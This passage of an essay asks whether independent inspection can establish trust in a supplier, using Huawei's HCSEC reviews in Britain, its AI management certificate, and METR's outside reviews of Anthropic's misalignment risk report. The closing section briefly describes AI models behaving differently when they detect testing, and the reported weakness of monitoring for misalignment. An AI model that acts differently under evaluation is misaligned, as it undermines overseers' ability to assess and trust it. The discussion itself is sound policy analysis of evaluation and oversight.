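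It is more like another request in the EurActiv interview, for a convention in which states would agree not to hack computers in other countries. No laboratory could certify that agreement, because it was a promise about how governments behave. A commitment to keep humans in control of AI is partly the same kind of promise. The proposed independent checks could become a product standard if governments agreed on what to check. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

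## Can independent testing settle whether a supplier deserves trust?

Independent testing can partly settle whether a supplier deserves trust. Outside inspectors can judge how well the supplier builds its products and, with much more work, check that customers receive the version the inspectors saw. They can't discover what a government might order the supplier to do in future. Britain examined Huawei's equipment this way for a decade, and the published results are the best available test of Suffolk's argument.

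### Many eyes

Suffolk wanted "many eyes and many hands" on a vendor's code, processes and tests. In June 2019 he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Huawei let any country and any company inspect its products. He believed that the more people were "looking, inspecting, poking and prodding", the better the chance of finding something, though he didn't expect them to find every flaw. He said Huawei didn't care whether they found one problem or 100. He also promised that Huawei would meet any standard or obtain any certificate a government required.

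The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of inspectors has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. One team will miss it 70 percent of the time, but five teams working independently will all miss it only about 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). The gain shrinks if the teams use the same tools and so overlook the same things. It disappears if each team receives a different version of the software, because then only one team has examined each version.

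Suffolk claimed only that inspection finds flaws, which is true. Ken Hu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, made a broader claim at the company's transparency centres, which are inspection sites like the one in Dongguan. His slogan was that trust should be based on facts that others can verify. That is enough only if everything that matters about a supplier is a fact someone can check.

### Who ran the centre in Banbury?

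HCSEC opened in November 2010. Huawei owned it, employed its staff and funded it through a budget agreed each year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine and sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level required for intelligence service members.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that Huawei employees could be independent enough to evaluate the company's products, and recommended that GCHQ employ the evaluation centre's staff. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, rejected this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest. But Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, and he thought outsiders would struggle to get the same access to its code and engineers.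 He recommended an Oversight Board instead, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy.

The Board hired Ernst & Young to audit HCSEC's independence every year, at the government's expense, and the auditors found no major concerns. The inspectors' results are stronger evidence of independence, because they repeatedly embarrassed Huawei, which paid the inspectors, and the Board's members, including Huawei's, unanimously agreed the reports. The arrangement showed a weakness in 2020, when a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analysed, and the Board objected.

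### What the inspectors found

In 2018 HCSEC completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger network set-ups, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The Board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and it saw no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier.

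HCSEC found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, in the software of one 4G base station. OpenSSL is a free, widely used library of encryption code, and people regularly find and fix security holes in it. An engineer fixing a hole would have had to find and update every affected copy. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

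Huawei's coding rules required programmers to copy data with safe functions, which check that the data fits into the space set aside for it. In some places, the inspectors found a line that turned the safe function back into the unsafe one. A reviewer skimming the rest of the code would have seen only the approved name. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

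HCSEC's inspectors were security-cleared Huawei employees whose job was to find flaws and report them to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei. GovInsider's interview with Suffolk instead described intelligence agents at Banbury vetting Huawei technology and "certifying it as safe to use across the United Kingdom". The wording is GovInsider's, so Suffolk may not have put it that way. Nothing in the Board's reports amounts to a certificate of safety. The Board said it had no power to direct what operators bought, and about half a year before the interview it had given only limited assurance.

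Suffolk told MPs that Huawei already met all of the British government's published security standards and every security requirement in its customers' contracts. If that was true, a company could meet all those standards and requirements and still ship software with the flaws that HCSEC found. This supports his complaint that governments and buyers asked for too little, but it also makes his promise to meet any standard less reassuring.

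### Two billion dollars

Guo Ping, then Huawei's chairman, responded to the 2019 report by claiming that the Board had confirmed there were no backdoors in Huawei's equipment, and added that the company's "front doors are always open" (Huawei, 2019). Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding problems meant HCSEC was working properly, and called for higher common standards.

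The second argument is fair, and the NCSC made it too. Guo's claim goes too far. The NCSC had said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it knew about, but that leaves open what else the equipment might contain.

Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. The Board was sceptical and called this "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It pointed to similar promises in Suffolk's 2012 white paper, from which it had seen no discernible improvement. In 2016 HCSEC had reported many of the problems in how Huawei managed its code, but Huawei rejected the findings, a problem that more inspectors would not have solved.

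Suffolk was more candid than Guo. Norman Lamb asked Suffolk whether Huawei had failed to communicate its progress or had made too little, and Suffolk answered, "I think it is both". He said the first upgraded products were already at HCSEC, and that covering everything in use in Britain would take three to five years.

The later reports support Suffolk's claims about particular repairs but not about the larger change. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019, the NCSC found limited improvements. HCSEC had found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei's fix introduced another major problem. A product that had gone through the $2 billion programme still had significant vulnerabilities.

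A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) said that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported in 2020. Huawei and the operators had also made good progress in replacing an outdated operating system, despite the pandemic. Yet the inspectors kept finding new problems, and their work still pointed to "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected.

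The programme was due to finish in 2023, but there is no public verdict on the result. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, apparently from 2023, reported that no Oversight Board report had come out since 2021. It cited the Telegraph, which said Nadine Dorries, a former culture secretary, had decided against publication.

### Matching the code to the equipment

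A good inspection result is worth little if the customer receives a different product from the one inspected. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. HCSEC examined Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had produced in China. To confirm that those binaries matched the code it had examined, HCSEC had to compile that code itself and show that the result was equivalent to Huawei's version.

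At first, matching a product to its source code was nearly impossible because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its tools were so old or erratic that the same source code could produce different results. In the 2019 report, the NCSC could not be confident that the code HCSEC had read was the code running in Britain. HCSEC then matched eight builds to their source code during 2019, and Huawei promised to make this possible for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. Testers can therefore check for a match, but they have to repeat the check after every update. A match also proves nothing about the quality of the code.

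HCSEC's experience also exposed a problem for Suffolk's many eyes approach, because an open invitation to inspect is worth much more if everyone inspects the same product. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and HCSEC had to examine each. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not benefit from inspections in other countries.

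Vicky Ford, a member of the committee, asked Suffolk about the Financial Times's suggestion that Huawei could use software updates to insert vulnerabilities between inspections. He replied that attackers have easier options, such as unpatched software, and compared them to a burglar who avoids a house with the lights on and a barking dog. That may be true of outsiders, but Ford was asking about the supplier, which already has access. When she pressed him on safeguards, he gave a better answer, saying that Huawei divided its engineers' duties so that no one person had access to everything.

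### A backdoor that looks like a mistake

Andrew Martin, the Oxford professor, told MPs that an inspection can rule out little. He noted that HCSEC had 38 staff, and said that if 38 people could rid a multi-billion-pound company's products of security problems, every such company would hire them. Finding flaws in Huawei's code seemed to him like "shooting fish in a barrel", but proving that none remained was impossible. He still thought the work worthwhile, because buyers learn from it how much assurance they have, even if that is very little.

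An MP then asked how easily inspectors could tell an accidental flaw from a deliberate backdoor. Martin said that anyone designing a backdoor would first make it look like a mistake, and that if they were halfway competent there would be "no way to tell". Neither Huawei's sloppy code nor the absence of an obvious backdoor can therefore prove whether it was spying. A deliberate flaw is also easier to hide in messy software, so Huawei's poor engineering made suspicion of its motives harder to dispel.

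### Can a lawyer's opinion do what a test can't?

MPs wanted to know what China's 2017 national intelligence law could require of Huawei. Julian Lewis read out article 14, which lets the intelligence agencies request "necessary support, assistance and co-operation" from organisations and citizens, and asked why Suffolk wouldn't admit that the article bound Huawei.

Suffolk first said that no Chinese law obliged Huawei to work with the government "on anything whatsoever". After more questions, he said more narrowly that the law did not require Huawei to do anything that weakened its security. He based this on advice from professors of Chinese law, which the London law firm Clifford Chance had reviewed, and on a public clarification from the Chinese government. He also said that no government had ever asked Huawei to weaken its products. Lewis called his reading of the law "entirely unbelievable".

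Suffolk said the law was unclear and customers were worried about it, which was a sensible reason for Huawei to ask for advice. But advice on what the law requires can't guarantee how the Chinese government will read the law in a crisis, or that it won't pass another one. When Bill Grant, another member, said the advice was untested, Suffolk agreed that it had never been tested in court.

Suffolk said the leaks by Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, had shown that capable governments can break into most things, including Huawei's servers. This was a fair point, since a government doesn't need a supplier's help to spy. But a supplier that cooperates makes spying much easier, and HCSEC had no way of testing whether Huawei would cooperate.

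### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using vendors it considered a heightened risk, subject to restrictions, which in Huawei's case included HCSEC's continued work. But on 14 July 2020 the government advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products and announced that Huawei would be out of Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

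The stated reason was that in May 2020 the United States had tightened its controls on goods made abroad with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the NCSC feared that it and HCSEC would then be unable to give enough assurance about some products. The worry was plausible because Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and HCSEC's early work on the redesigned products in late 2019 suggested that examining their hardware would take much more effort.

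Britain didn't claim to have found a backdoor, and it didn't base its decision on the defects in Huawei's code, which it had known about when it let the company stay in January. The Oversight Board had no input into either decision. The US government had also been urging Britain to exclude Huawei, and that pressure may have mattered more than Britain officially acknowledged. Suffolk could reasonably object that Britain removed a vendor that was cooperating with inspectors because of a foreign government's trade rule. But the episode also shows that this kind of trust is fragile. It depended on a stable supply chain as well as on honest engineers and competent inspectors, and one new US rule undermined it.

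The deadline is still 2027, as far as is known. It is unclear how much Huawei equipment remains in British 5G networks in late 2026, or whether the Oversight Board still writes reports.

### What Huawei's AI certificate covers

In March 2026 Huawei received a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, from SGS, a Swiss testing and inspection company. The certificate covers Huawei's work in network and computing infrastructure, phones and other devices, cloud services, energy and cars (SGS, 2026). SGS assessed how Huawei governs AI at each stage, from handling data and developing models to monitoring them in use. SGS gives Huawei's Global Cybersecurity Officer as Sean Yang, who ran the GSPO Office in 2019. That title is close to Suffolk's, so Yang may have taken over at least part of his job.

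ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. Suppose Huawei offers a chatbot that might give dangerous medical advice. An auditor can check that the company has a procedure for testing it, that someone is responsible for the results, and that staff record failures and follow them up. But a hospital can't learn from the certificate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The standard sets no limit, so one certified company's chatbot could fail ten times as often as another's.

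HCSEC's findings illustrate the difference. Huawei had made its secure coding rules mandatory in 2013, and an auditor could have confirmed that they existed. The inspectors read the code and found that programmers often ignored the rules. When the Board asked for a plan to repair the 4G base station, Huawei mostly described its processes and their goals rather than what the inspectors had seen in the product. A careful auditor who sampled the records might have caught some of this. The certificate is still useful, since outsiders will struggle to inspect a company that keeps poor records of its own models. But it doesn't show what the Chinese government could require of Huawei.

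### An outside review of Anthropic

Testing an AI model directly is harder than testing a router, which has a specification. A large model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of that document in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its own estimate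 from "very low" in February.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

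This review was much more limited than HCSEC's. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas HCSEC had Huawei's source code and replicas of operators' networks. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Even so, readers have to trust Anthropic's description of its own models.

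With AI too, the version tested may differ from the version delivered. A model's behaviour in use depends on the filters around it as well as on the model itself. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. Someone who tested the model with its filters on would have learned little about those chats.

In November METR published two more pieces, after Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October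 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

HCSEC's inspectors also worked with a company's confidential information, but the Oversight Board's reports in its first years gave enough technical detail for outside engineers to judge whether its conclusions were fair. That detail included the number of copies of OpenSSL in a base station.
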